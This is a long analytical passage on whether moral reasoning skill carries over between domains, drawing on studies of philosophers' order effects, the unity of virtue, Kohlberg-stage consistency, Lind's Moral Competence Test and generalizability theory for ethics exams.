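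If they are right, the nurse can use her everyday expertise anywhere, but she may need to work alongside conservationists, rather than read about them, to judge well about the island. Collins himself spent three decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, until he could talk about their subject as they do.

But a person can learn to talk like a group without learning to judge well. A man who spent years among plantation owners in 1840 would have picked up much tacit knowledge about how they discussed slavery, including which objections nobody raised. Priaulx and colleagues say that whether a person is exercising the everyday skill largely doesn't depend on whether others agree with her moral decisions. Their account could therefore explain why moral habits differ between a hospital and a conservation agency without showing that either group has the right ones.

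### Order effects in philosophers' judgments

Singer expects training in moral argument to improve people's judgments. This is hard to check directly because philosophers disagree about the right answers. But the right answers, whatever they are, shouldn't depend on the order of the questions.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave hypothetical cases to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Changing the order of the cases shifted all three groups' judgments by similar amounts. It also affected which principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. After one order, 62 per cent of them accepted the doctrine of double effect, according to which it is worse to harm one person as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. After another, 46 per cent did.

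In a second study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions that would make the effect smaller. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In one, you can flip a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, you can stop it by pushing a hiker into its path or, in a variant, by dropping someone through a trapdoor. They also told half the participants to think about arguments on both sides and about other versions of each case, and made them wait at least fifteen seconds before answering.

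Participants rated flipping the switch on a scale where 7 means extremely bad. Their average rating was 3.2 when they considered the switch first and 4.2 when they had just considered pushing or dropping someone. The table shows how many participants gave both cases the same score.

| | Switch case first | Switch case second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who read the pushing case | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone who read the trapdoor case | 46% | 70% |
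| Philosophy professors who specialise in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

Philosophers as a whole shifted about as much as everyone else. In one analysis they shifted slightly less, but that could easily be chance. The instructions to reflect roughly doubled the time people took but did not reduce the effect. Specialists in ethics shifted by 30 percentage points and other philosophers by 10. With only 99 specialists, that difference may be chance, but there is no sign that specialists do better. If these 99 are typical, at least three in ten specialists would have compared the two cases differently had they read them in the other order.

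The researchers also asked about a disaster that would kill several hundred people if nothing were done. Participants chose between saving some of them for certain and gambling on saving all or none. When the options were worded in terms of how many people would be saved, 32 per cent of philosophers and 43 per cent of non-philosophers gambled. When the same outcomes were worded in terms of how many would die, 79 per cent of philosophers and 83 per cent of non-philosophers did.

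In the second study, unlike in earlier work, the order of the cases made no detectable difference to whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect (59 against 62 per cent). The effect on judgments about cases looks more robust, and Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later work has confirmed it. Some of the shifts might be reasonable. David Mandel has suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". But Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that the wording should then have had the same effect whether people read it first or second, and it didn't.

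These results count against Singer's hope that training protects people from bias, at least when they judge quickly. They also give step 1 some support. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite other research in which philosophers did better than comparison groups on mathematical puzzles with tempting wrong answers and at evaluating arguments. Philosophers may well be better than most people at general reasoning without having steadier moral judgment. Singer could reply that fifteen seconds of reflection is nothing like philosophers' best work, which they do over months while colleagues criticize every draft.

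The studies provide much less evidence about transfer. Trolley problems are familiar to philosophers, and 77 per cent of those in the second study said they already knew both the problem and the doctrine of double effect. Since their training didn't make their judgments steadier even on these problems, the study couldn't show whether steadiness carries over to a hospital. As in the Defining Issues Test, participants also didn't have to notice a moral issue for themselves. To learn about step 3, researchers would first have to find training that improves judgment in one domain and then test the same people in another.

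### One practical wisdom

The debate about virtue starts from Aristotle. Virtue involves more than moral competence, since it includes having the right feelings and acting well. But the part of it that Aristotle called *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, comes close to competence. It is the ability to see what is good to do in a particular situation and to understand why. Badhwar (2013), in *Moral Character*, and other philosophers find in Aristotle an argument that the virtues come together:

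1. Every virtue requires practical wisdom.
2. Practical wisdom is a single ability, because it concerns what is good in a human life as a whole.
3. Anyone who has practical wisdom has every virtue.
4. So anyone who has one virtue has them all.

Julia Annas, a contemporary defender of this tradition, supports the first premise with an example. To become generous, a child has to do more than give things away. She has to learn not to give away what belongs to someone else, which takes fairness, and to find out what the other person wants, which takes real interest in other people. She also needs tact. The third premise depends on Aristotle's view that vice distorts what people see as worth doing. For example, a coward who watches a colleague bully a patient will find it easy to believe that speaking up would only make things worse.

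If the argument works, step 3 is doubtful, because the wisdom the nurse shows on the ward would be the same ability she needs on the island.

Suppose a children's doctor checks every dose twice and phones a mother at nine in the evening to correct a small mistake in what he told her about her son's medicine. In the same week he forgets to collect his daughter from swimming, for the third time, and he hasn't noticed that she no longer mentions her best friend. Most people know somebody like this. A follower of Aristotle has to say that the doctor isn't really conscientious at work, however good his record, and that he may be acting only from pride in that record or fear of lawsuits.

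### Badhwar's limited unity

Neera Badhwar proposed a compromise in her 1996 paper "The Limited Unity of Virtue". A blog post, *What's up with the unity of the virtues?* (2021), quotes its three claims:

- Having a virtue in one domain of life doesn't imply having that virtue, or any other, in another domain.
- It does imply being free of vice, and of ignorance about the basic elements of other people's good, in most other domains.
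- Within a single domain, each virtue requires the others.

She uses "domain" to mean a part of someone's life, such as friendships or work. In her view, the doctor can be truly conscientious with his patients, provided he is also fair, kind and brave with them. He can also be a careless father, though hardly a cruel one. The second claim matters for step 3 because it implies that part of what makes him good at work carries over to his home life.

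Her main argument is that virtue in every domain would be too demanding for anyone. It would require a deep understanding of oneself, other people and human institutions, along with the right emotional habits in every domain, and life is too short to acquire all of this. In *Reasoning about Wrong Reasons, No Reasons, and Reasons of Virtue* (Badhwar, 2014), she adds that even a rare person who behaves well in every part of daily life is bound to believe some false theory about government, markets or drugs, and so will sometimes vote or teach badly. She also cites a passage in which Aristotle himself says that some people who are cowards in war face the loss of money with confidence.

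Badhwar's argument is convincing against the claim that anybody is wise about everything, but it leaves open where a person's wisdom ends. Her examples come from ordinary observation, such as heroes of noble causes who had surprising flaws as husbands or fathers. They show that people who behave well in public life often fail to do so at home, but not whether they also lack moral understanding there.

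### Doris and the honesty studies

John Doris thinks people's traits are much narrower than Badhwar does. In *Lack of Character* (2002) he argued that we find only local traits, such as being brave when sailing with friends in rough weather, because trivial features of a situation can stop people from acting on their values. Badhwar describes one example, an experiment in which 80 per cent of people helped a seemingly injured man pick up his books, but only 15 per cent did when a loud lawnmower was running.

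Critics of broad character traits often cite a much older study from the 1920s, in which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when it seemed no one would find out. In one test, children marked their own papers after the researchers had secretly copied the answers. In others, they reported their own athletic results or had a chance to keep some coins. The average correlation between one kind of test and another was only about 0.23. If the scores follow a bell curve, a child who was more honest than average on one test would be more honest than average on another about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the tests were unrelated.

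Averaging over many tests makes children look more consistent. If any two tests correlate at 0.23, children's averages on nine tests should correlate at about 0.73 with their averages on nine others. Badhwar similarly notes that a skein of wool is still pretty red if most of its strands are. But the nine tests would have to come from many settings. You might learn a lot about whether a child cheats at arithmetic by giving her nine chances to do it, but little about whether she steals.

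These studies measured what people did, whereas step 3 is about what they can judge. A boy who changes his answers, for example, usually knows he is cheating. Annas and others also object that such experiments ignore how people see their situation. A girl who lies in a party game may think that honesty doesn't matter there, and she may be right, as with bluffing at poker. If so, the researchers would be wrong to count her as inconsistent.

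Badhwar also replies to Doris that somebody who could understand only one sentence of English wouldn't understand English at all, because understanding requires some generality. Similarly, a man who is fearless only on a boat with his friends doesn't understand what is worth risking his life for. If so, anyone who is wise on a ward must be able to handle a fair range of new situations, but this doesn't show that the range extends to an island.

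### Whether the doctor understands his daughter

To find out what the doctor lacks, we could tell him about a colleague who keeps forgetting to collect his daughter and hasn't noticed that she has lost her best friend. If the doctor sees at once what is wrong and says that somebody should talk to the man, his competence extends to family life and he only fails to act on it at home, perhaps because he doesn't have the checklists and nurses that remind him at the hospital. If he says that children are resilient and the girl has her mother, his competence stops at the hospital. The example supports step 3 only if he gives the second kind of answer, and people who cite careless fathers against the unity of virtue seldom say which kind of father they mean.

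Annas would say that keeping work and home separate in his thinking harms the doctor either way. She discusses a trial lawyer whose adversarial habits serve her in court but distress her family, and argues that such a person will keep facing conflicts between the two that she can't foresee. The doctor might have to choose between staying with a patient who is slightly worse and handing over to a capable colleague to attend his daughter's concert. If he doesn't understand what the concert means to her, he will stay too often, and everyone at work will mistake this for devotion. His poor understanding of his family can therefore lead him to make a bad decision at the hospital. This is a strong argument for some unity between domains that regularly make competing demands on the same person. It is weaker for the nurse, who will rarely have to choose between a patient's needs and a goat's.

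Rosalind Hursthouse, another philosopher in Aristotle's tradition, argues that we already believe in some unity, because we are surprised to learn that a man who ran into a burning building to save a stranger is also a rapist. The blog post answers that this surprise shows only that we expect good traits to go together more often than not. We would also be surprised if someone who can lift heavier weights than his friend lost to him at arm wrestling, but lifting and arm wrestling are still different abilities. Such a correlation is compatible with the weak thesis, but a strong correlation is not compatible with the middle thesis.

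Daniel Russell defends the unity of virtue only as an ideal, and agrees that it is highly implausible as a description of actual people. The ideal may give the nurse something to aim at, but her colleagues can't infer from her work on the ward that she has reached it.

Even if virtue is united, it would be hard to use that to predict anyone's conduct. On Aristotle's view, the doctor's carelessness at home proves that he never had true virtue at work, but nobody could have known this from his hospital record alone. They would have had to look at how he treats his daughter, which is what people who want to test each domain separately recommend anyway.

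Annas also considers the objection that a fully virtuous person would have to be good at everything, since helping the wounded or the suicidal takes specialised knowledge. She thinks it absurd to expect a virtuous person to be a doctor, a psychiatrist and a plumber. People can have a virtue, she replies, without having had equal opportunities to exercise it. The blog post compares this to saying that someone who has never touched a piano has the talents of a maestro. The comparison is a little unfair, because a good violinist will learn the piano faster than someone new to music. The nurse may likewise learn to judge the cull faster than most people, which is consistent with step 3.

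## How the same people reason in different settings

Someone would have to question the children's doctor about both family life and medicine to find out whether he understands them equally well. Psychologists have questioned prisoners, athletes and students in this way since the 1970s, often to test a claim of Kohlberg's that, if true, would largely rule out step 3.

### Kohlberg's claim of consistency

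Kohlberg sorted people into six stages by the reasons they gave, whatever their verdict. Someone who says that Heinz should steal the drug because he needs his wife is reasoning at Stage 2, which is based on self-interest and the exchange of favours. At Stage 3 people appeal to being a good husband or friend, at Stage 4 to the law and the order of society, and at Stage 5 to the rights that laws exist to protect.

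Kohlberg thought that people pass through the stages in a fixed order and that each new stage replaces the one before. A person should therefore interpret every moral conflict through the stage she has reached, whether it is about a drug, a debt or a strike. Carpendale (1990) explains in *Selfish Incentive, Moral Choice, and Moral Justification* that people moving between two stages may mix them, so their scores on different dilemmas can differ by half a stage. The claim would be false if many people dropped a full stage whenever the subject changed.

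Even if the claim is true, the nurse could reason at the same stage about goats as about patients and still misjudge the cull. Kohlberg believed that people at Stage 5 agree about what is right in most situations. But Regan and Callicott presumably both reason at that stage, and they disagree about whether it is right to shoot goats.

### Prisoners and athletes

For *The Moral Atmosphere of the Prison* (1971), Scharf interviewed 34 inmates of a youth reformatory, using the standard dilemmas and new ones based on conflicts that inmates and guards really had. In 1972 he, Kohlberg and Joseph Hickey reported that inmates tended to reason at a lower stage about prison life than about the standard dilemmas.

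Kohlberg stood by his claim, replying that his test measures the highest stage a person is capable of, and that a harsh environment such as a traditional prison can make people reason below that stage. This is plausible for prisons. An inmate who says he wouldn't report a theft because informers get beaten is giving a Stage 2 reason, but he is also describing his situation accurately, and an inmate capable of higher-stage reasoning might say the same.

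The reply works less well for sport. In *Divergence in Moral Reasoning About Sport and Everyday Life*, Bredemeier and Shields (1984) compared how 120 high school and college basketball players, swimmers and nonathletes answered dilemmas from both settings. In a sport dilemma, a player might have to decide whether to injure an opponent because his coach told him to. Participants gave less mature answers about sport. According to *Prosocial and antisocial behaviour in sport versus education*, a larger share of their sport answers were at the least mature level, where people see a conflict mainly in terms of their own needs.

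Brenda Bredemeier and David Shields suggested that players set aside some of their usual duties when a game begins, which they called "bracketed morality". They didn't conclude that athletes lack moral ability. A tennis player doesn't have to consider how much her opponent would like to win, because the opponent looks after that herself and the umpire looks after the rules. If they are right, part of the gap reflects a different view of what the setting permits, as with the nurse's bluffs at poker. That view can be mistaken, for example if a player thinks that agreeing to play football means agreeing to have your knee broken on purpose.

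Both results are hard to reconcile with the simple view that people learn to judge well by practising in a domain. On that view, inmates should reason best about prison and athletes about sport. Both groups reasoned worse about the setting they knew well than about a story of a stranger and a drug, so experience in a domain can evidently also teach people the excuses that are common there.

Some findings also suggested consistency. In later work by Bredemeier and Shields, college basketball players gave less mature answers than nonathletes about both sport and daily life. *Bracketed Morality Revisited* (2013) asked two groups, of 331 and 372 people, how often they helped or harmed teammates, opponents and other students at their university. In most cases their behaviour in sport was highly correlated with their behaviour at university, although they reported treating opponents worse than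 fellow students. The correlation may be too high because the behaviour was self-reported, and people who overstate how well they behave in one setting will probably do so in the other. It also concerns conduct more than judgment.

### Selling damaged goods

Jeremy Carpendale and Dennis Krebs gave forty people two dilemmas about business and two of Kohlberg's, and told half to address their answers to a business audience and half to a philosophical one. Participants reasoned at a lower stage about the business dilemmas than about Kohlberg's. One business dilemma, about selling a business, produced Stage 2 reasoning whichever audience they addressed. The other did so mainly among people addressing the business audience, while those addressing the philosophical audience treated it as a philosophical problem and used higher stages. This suggests that the people addressing the business audience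 could also have reasoned at a higher stage about that dilemma. They seem to have chosen reasons they thought business people would accept.

Carpendale followed this up by asking forty male university students to imagine selling a used article with several defects and to decide how much to tell the buyer. The price they could charge ranged from $2 if they revealed everything to $20 if they revealed nothing. Half were told that they would keep the money and that the buyer was another participant. The students also answered two of Kohlberg's dilemmas, about whether Heinz should steal the drug and whether a judge should punish him for it.

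On a scale from 100 (Stage 1) to 500 (Stage 5), the men averaged 342 on Kohlberg's dilemmas and 241 on the sale. All 40 scored lower on the sale, 11 by half a stage and 29 by a full stage or more, which Kohlberg's claim rules out.

Some of the drop comes from the questions. Carpendale asked everyone to give reasons for hiding the defects as well as for revealing them, and 93 per cent of the reasons for hiding them were at Stage 2, such as that the seller needs the money. Kohlberg's dilemmas also ask for reasons on both sides, but people can give respectable reasons both for saving a life and for obeying the law, whereas it is hard to think of a noble reason for hiding defects. The men who favoured honesty averaged 295 when they argued for it. This is still about half a stage below the average on Kohlberg's dilemmas, but it is much weaker evidence against Kohlberg than the headline figure.

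Measurement error can't explain the rest. A second scorer, who didn't know the hypotheses, rescored a quarter of the answers and assigned the same stage nine times out of ten. Random errors would also have raised some men's scores and lowered others', but all forty men's scores fell.

Ninety per cent of the men said that moral considerations influenced their decision, which suggests that most didn't share Albert Carr's view that business has its own rules. Carpendale has data on what half the men thought was right, and most of those men thought they should reveal nearly everything and charge about $4.55. The men actually chose average prices of $8.50 in the group playing for real money and $11.95 in the other group. So the typical participant knew he ought to be more honest than he was. In the terms used for the children's doctor, this is mostly a failure to act on a judgment, and it doesn't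 support step 3.

Carpendale had expected real money to make people greedier, so the difference between the two prices is a surprise. He suggests that real money made the buyer's loss real too. The men who said they could picture the buyer clearly tended to reveal more. He came up with this explanation after seeing the result, so it needs testing, but it is a reason not to assume that people judge worse in real situations than on paper.

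### Why a lower score can still predict well

Carpendale also found that scores on the two kinds of dilemma correlated at 0.55. This correlation matters more than the 101-point drop for the middle thesis, that success in one domain poorly predicts success in another. If every student scored exactly one stage lower on selling than on Heinz, their Heinz scores would still predict their selling scores perfectly.

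If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.55 means that a man who scores above average on Kohlberg's dilemmas has about a 69 per cent chance of scoring above average on the sale dilemma. The corresponding figure for Hartshorne and May's honesty tests was 57 per cent. With only forty men, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.7. The underlying link may also be stronger than the observed one, because a single dilemma measures reasoning imprecisely, which pulls correlations towards zero.

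Even when people's stages of moral reasoning correlate across settings, their stage in one setting may not predict how well they decide in another. In the study with Krebs, people who made more selfish choices in the business dilemmas also gave less mature reasons there, but their selfishness was not significantly related to their scores on Kohlberg's dilemmas. An employer could use a salesman's answers about Heinz to guess how he would talk about honesty, but would learn little about how much he would hide from customers.

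Other studies differ on how far people's reasoning drops. Carpendale counts sixteen studies that compared Kohlberg's dilemmas with other dilemmas. Eight of them, including the prison study, used early versions of the scoring system, which correlate only weakly with the later one. Of the other eight, three supported Kohlberg's claim and five found lower scores on the other dilemmas. Wark's *The Effects of Sex, Sex-role, and Dilemma* also found lower scores when 110 undergraduates described real-life dilemmas, with the lowest scores for dilemmas that involved them personally.

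That last result suggests that self-interest may explain much of the difference. Heinz's problem sets one moral demand against another, but Carpendale's sets a moral demand against the seller's own profit. To separate the effects of business and temptation, researchers could ask the same students what an adviser with no stake in the sale should recommend. The nurse has no stake in the goats, so some of the business results may not apply to her.

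A German project that began in 1994 followed business apprentices for years and studied how their moral reasoning varied between situations. *Homogeneity of Moral Judgement?* points out that, even in Kohlberg's own data, a person's answers are usually spread around the stage she uses most. Kohlberg could call the spread measurement error, but people may instead be adapting their reasoning to the situation. If the same apprentice reasons at a lower stage in the same kind of situation year after year, adaptation is the more likely explanation, because measurement errors wouldn't repeat that way.

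### Lind's test

In Lind's Moral Competence Test, people judge arguments written by someone else. In *Moral competence and the democratic way of living*, Lind includes in moral competence the ability to judge and act by one's own moral principles, and to settle conflicts by discussion instead of force. He thought a good sign of this ability is being able to appreciate a good argument for the side one opposes.

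1. Participants read about workers who suspect their managers of listening in on them. Two of the workers break into the company's offices and take the evidence. Participants say whether this was right.
2. They rate six arguments for the break-in and six against it, from −4 (completely unacceptable) to +4 (completely acceptable). There is one argument on each side for each of Kohlberg's stages.
3. They do the same for a doctor who gives a dying woman a fatal dose of morphine at her request.
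4. A formula calculates how much of the variation in the 24 ratings follows the stage of the argument. The result, from 0 to 100, is the C-score.

The table uses invented ratings of only four arguments, two from a high stage and two from a low one, to show what leads to a high score under the formula.

| Argument | Rates by quality | Rates by side | Does some of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stage, for | +3 | +3 | +4 |
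| High stage, against | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| Low stage, for | −3 | +3 | 0 |
| Low stage, against | −3 | −3 | −4 |
| **C-score** | **100** | **0** | **50** |

The 50 in the last column comes from comparing two sums. The squared distances of the ratings from their average, which is zero, add up to 32. If each rating is replaced with the average for its stage, which is +2 for the high stage and −2 for the low one, the squared distances add up to 16, which is half of 32.

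The formula gives full marks to somebody who consistently prefers the worst arguments, because it checks only whether arguments of the same stage get the same rating. Lind can reply that hardly anybody does this, since people in many countries prefer the higher stages. Random answers are a bigger problem. Someone who ticked boxes at random would score about 22 on average, because with only four arguments per stage, some stages would get higher ratings by luck. The usual guidelines count anything from 10 to 29 as "medium" competence. Many real people score lower than they would by answering at random, because their ratings follow their opinions.

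Faiciuc (2023) compared Lind's test with a questionnaire about moral reasons in three studies, and the questionnaire seemed to better reflect impartial concern for others. In two American samples totaling 772 people, higher C-scores went with more dogmatism and less democratic attitudes after controlling for which stages people preferred. Lind would expect the opposite, so a difference in C-scores between two settings doesn't necessarily mean a difference in moral competence in the sense that matters for step 3.

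### Moral segmentation

One can calculate separate C-scores for the workers' dilemma and the doctor's dilemma. In Germany the two scores are usually close. Lind and others found that people in several Latin American countries scored much lower on the doctor's dilemma, a difference the researchers called moral segmentation.

Lind's main explanation is religious authority. Many people in these countries are Catholics, and the Church forbids euthanasia. A believer may treat the question as closed and reject all six arguments for the doctor without weighing them, even though she carefully weighs the arguments about the break-in. In *Relation between Moral Competence and Religiosity*, Trups-Kalne and Dimdiņš studied 361 people in Latvia to find out whether caring more about concerns like authority and purity explains why people with orthodox or conservative religious views tend to score lower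 on Lind's test.

If this explanation is right, the gap mostly reflects a different view of the rules. Suppose a woman believes that nobody may ever kill an innocent person, and rates every argument for the fatal dose at −4. Her C-score will be low, but she may understand those arguments perfectly well and think that a stronger reason overrides them. Whether she lacks competence depends on whether she is right about euthanasia, which the test was designed not to measure. One could test her ability by asking her which of the six arguments a thoughtful opponent would find most convincing.

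Professional training may be another cause. At one medical school, researchers tested 394 students in 2011 and 486 in 2012. Those further into the course scored lower and showed more segmentation, even though the course should have prepared them for the doctor's dilemma in particular. They may have learned that euthanasia is illegal and stopped thinking about it, or learned to defer to senior doctors. But the researchers compared separate groups of students at different stages of the course, so the groups may have differed from the start.

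The test itself could also create a gap. Since random answers raise the C-score, people with firm opinions about euthanasia but none about burgling an office might score higher on the workers' dilemma just because they answer it carelessly. *Evaluating ChatGPT’s moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* reports that ChatGPT also told the arguments apart less well in the doctor's dilemma, so those twelve arguments may be harder to sort. Such an artefact wouldn't easily explain why the gap is large in some countries and small in others, unless people in those countries also care about different things.

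Even a real gap would be weak evidence of domain specificity, since each domain is represented by only one case. A Catholic nurse might refuse to weigh arguments about euthanasia but weigh arguments about who gets the last intensive care bed as well as anyone. Her competence would then be limited on the topic of euthanasia rather than across medical ethics.

### Tests for particular professions

Muriel Bebeau and Stephen Thoma used the term "intermediate concepts" for ideas, such as informed consent and professional autonomy, that are more specific than general moral theory but more general than the rules in a professional code. A dentist can have mature ideas about justice and still not know what informed consent requires when a patient wants healthy teeth pulled, and the code may not mention the case. Bebeau and Thoma designed a test of these concepts for dentistry. It describes a case,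 lists possible actions and reasons, and asks people to pick the best and the worst. The score depends on how closely their choices match those of experienced dentists and ethicists.

People who do well on the dental test tend to do well on the Defining Issues Test, but the correlation is far from perfect, so the dental test seems to measure something else as well. That could be moral competence in dentistry, which would support step 2, or it could be ordinary knowledge about teeth or familiarity with what experts in the profession approve of. Researchers could tell these apart by briefing nurses on the dental facts before they take the test, as in the proposed experiment on pay talks.

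Bebeau had already developed a test that comes closer to measuring the tax lawyer's failure. Dental students listen to a recorded conversation with a patient and respond as if they were the dentist. Nobody tells them what the moral problem is, and scorers check whether they noticed it. Scores on this test are also only modestly related to scores on the Defining Issues Test. This is useful evidence for step 1 because it suggests that students who rank moral considerations well in a list may still fail to notice them in a conversation. Testing step 3 would require the same students to listen to conversations from another profession too.

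How well moral development scores predict a person's judgments can vary within a single profession. A survey of 340 employed MBA students in Latvia and another country used 18 business scenarios, grouped into four kinds. Students with higher scores generally judged the scenarios more strictly, but seemingly not when the scenarios were about marketing strategy. Perhaps they saw exaggeration in advertising as normal business practice. A test of "business ethics" as a whole would have missed this exception.

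### Whether an ethics lesson spreads

The most direct way to test step 3 is to teach people about one moral problem and see whether they judge a different one better. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer came close to this in a 2020 study. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to one of two topics, the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Each group read an article on its topic and discussed it for fifty minutes.

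After the discussions, 43 per cent of the students who had discussed meat agreed that it is unethical to eat factory-farmed meat, compared with 29 per cent of those who had discussed charity. The researchers also obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. The share of larger purchases that included meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent among students who had discussed meat, and stayed at 52 per cent among those who had discussed charity.

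The charity lesson therefore had no visible effect on what students ate, although both topics involve giving something up to prevent suffering. On Singer's view, anyone who accepts the argument about distant strangers should find the argument about animals easier to accept. An hour is very little time for that, though. The study also doesn't measure competence unless one already agrees with Singer about meat, because a student who weighed the arguments well and still ordered a burger counts as unaffected.

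A better study would have students write judgments about a conservation case before and after a whole course in medical ethics. The markers would have to give credit for noticing what matters and weighing it sensibly, whatever verdict the students reached. If these students improved more than others who spent the term on statistics, some skill would have carried over from medical ethics to conservation.

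### What is known about transfer in general

Research on other kinds of learning gives some idea of whether moral skill carries over between settings. Thorndike and Woodworth trained people until they could estimate the areas of rectangles well. When the same people had to estimate larger areas or different shapes, much of the improvement disappeared. This counts against the idea that practice strengthens a general power of judgment, especially since these tasks are far more alike than moral decisions on a ward and on an island.

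Gick and Holyoak's experiments suggest one reason is that people don't always think of using an idea they already have. They asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy healthy tissue. Few people thought of aiming several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had first read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along separate roads. Most of these participants still didn't solve the problem on their own, but most did once the experimenters hinted that the story might help.

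This resembles the case of the tax lawyer, who agreed about the daughter as soon as the nurse pointed her out. If moral learning works the same way, people who miss a moral concern in an unfamiliar area may often be able to understand it but fail to notice it. A short prompt, such as "Who in this case has nobody speaking for them?", could then help the nurse more than a course on ecology.

Skills sometimes transfer on their own. In a 1988 study of graduate students, Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett found that training in psychology, and to a lesser degree in medicine, improved students' use of statistical principles in everyday problems, while training in chemistry did not. This may be because psychologists and doctors constantly reason about messy evidence from people who differ from each other. By analogy, serving on a hospital ethics committee that sees many kinds of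 case might prepare a nurse for new ones better than fifteen years of transfusion cases would.

In 2002 Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci argued that psychologists had disagreed about transfer for a century partly because they meant different things by "far" transfer. They listed six ways a new context can differ from the old: the subject, the place, the time since learning, the purpose, the people present, and the form of the task, such as writing or speaking. A skill that carries over when one of these changes can fail to carry over when several change at once.

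Most studies of moral reasoning vary little besides the topic. Carpendale's students answered questions about Heinz and about the sale in the same questionnaire. The nurse would be advising strangers in a place she has never worked, about a decision for which nobody has written out the options. The correlation of 0.55 is evidence that something is shared between settings, but the correlation between her record on the ward and her advice about the goats would probably be lower.

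## What a score in one domain says about another

A hospital could test its nurse on twenty cases like the transfusion, test her on twenty new cases of the same kind a month later, and get nearly the same score. The test would be reliable, but the conservation agency still wouldn't know how well she would judge the cull.

Step 5, the claim that an ethics test samples only some domains, is hard to dispute. Nobody has a complete list of domains, and any ethics exam or benchmark for language models has a limited length. According to step 6, the score supports conclusions about the sampled domains only, unless somebody shows transfer separately. How strict this rule should be depends on how much of the difference between people's scores comes from something that affects their performance in every domain.

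### Why a reliable test can generalize badly

Robert Brennan's *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (2000) describes a Californian science test in which students went round five stations to find out, for example, which materials conduct electricity and why the fish in a lake were dying. Differences between markers, which used to be examiners' main worry, accounted for almost none of the variation in scores. Differences in the students' overall level accounted for about 29 per cent. Another 48 per cent arose because the students' ranking changed from station to station, so that someone who was excellent with rocks might be ordinary with leaves. With one marker, the test would have needed nine stations to reach a reliability of 0.80.

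Whether a score is good enough depends on what its user wants to know. In Brennan's teaching module *Generalizability Theory* (1992), the user first has to choose a "universe of generalization", the full range of conditions to which the scores should apply. A hospital might choose all hospital cases, while someone who wants a good judge of moral questions in general would choose all domains. The same twenty answers can therefore give the hospital strong evidence but the other user only weak evidence.

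To see how different the answers can be, suppose many people judge cases from several domains. We can split the variation in their scores on single cases into three parts:

- G, the general part, is how much people differ in whatever helps them in every domain.
- D, the person-by-domain part, is how much people do better in some domains than their general level would suggest, as the nurse may do on the ward.
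- R, the remainder, is everything that changes from case to case within a domain. Perhaps she saw a similar patient last week, or the marker was in a hurry.

A test with more cases averages out more of R, but only a test with more domains averages out D. If a test covers k domains with n cases in each, the generalizability coefficient across domains is

G / (G + D/k + R/(kn)).

The coefficient is the variation we want to measure divided by all the variation that affects how people rank on the test. A coefficient of 1 would mean that the ranking reflects only general ability.

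With invented values of G = 0.20, D = 0.20 and R = 0.60, a test of twenty hospital cases has a D/k of 0.20 and an R/(kn) of 0.03, so the coefficient across domains is 0.20/0.43, or 0.47. But a hospital that cares only about hospital cases also wants to measure any special skill with them. D is then added to the numerator, and the coefficient is 0.40/0.43, or 0.93.

If scores follow a bell curve, a nurse who scores above average on this test has about an 88 per cent chance of scoring above average on a second set of twenty hospital cases. Her chance of doing so on twenty conservation cases is about 65 per cent.

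Adding hospital cases hardly helps with conservation. Even with infinitely many of them, R would disappear but D would remain, and the coefficient across domains would be 0.20/0.40. It can therefore never rise above 0.50, however long the nurse sits there. Spreading the same twenty cases over more domains works much better, but at a price:

| How the twenty cases are spread | Coefficient for one tested domain, using only its own cases | Coefficient across domains |
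|---|---|---|
| Twenty in one domain | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| Four in each of five domains | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| One in each of twenty domains | 0.40 | 0.83 |

A hospital hiring for its own ethics committee should prefer the first row, but somebody who doesn't know where the candidate will end up should prefer the second or third.

The values of G and D here are invented, and a test made up only of hospital cases would show only their sum. The coefficient would still be 0.93 if G were 0.40 and D were zero, and the score would then be as good a guide to conservation as to medicine. It would also be 0.93 if G were zero and D were 0.40, but then the score would be no guide to conservation at all. The hospital couldn't tell which was true from its own results, however carefully it analysed them. This is the best argument for step 6, and it doesn't assume that moral competence is domain-specific.

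The formula treats domains as a random sample from some larger set and uses a single D for all of them, but real domains aren't like that. Hospital scores probably predict judgments in a veterinary clinic better than judgments about an island. A coefficient "across domains" averages easy and hard predictions, so it could be quite misleading about the particular domain somebody cares about.

### The clinical ethics examinations

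In the early 1990s, the Toronto bioethicist Peter A. Singer (not the philosopher Peter Singer) and colleagues worked on a practical test of medical ethics. They used the format of the objective structured clinical examination, in which candidates move between stations. At each station, the candidate deals with an actor playing a patient or relative while an examiner scores what the candidate does.

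In *The ethics objective structured clinical examination*, Singer, Cohen and colleagues (1993) started with two ten-minute stations. At one, a daughter asks for an order not to resuscitate her mother, who is competent and knows nothing about the request. At the other, a competent elderly woman with heart failure asks not to have a breathing tube put back in if she gets worse. Two observers scored each of 69 foreign medical graduates. The observers agreed well, with coefficients of 0.79 and 0.75. At the first station, their marks out of ten differed by no more than one for 87 per cent of candidates.

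In *Evaluation of a multicenter ethics objective structured clinical examination*, Singer, Robb and colleagues (1994) tested 66 medical students and 33 residents at six stations. Scores from different stations agreed much less than scores from different observers, and the reliability of the total score was only 0.46. The residents did better than the students, which is some evidence that the stations measured something doctors learn.

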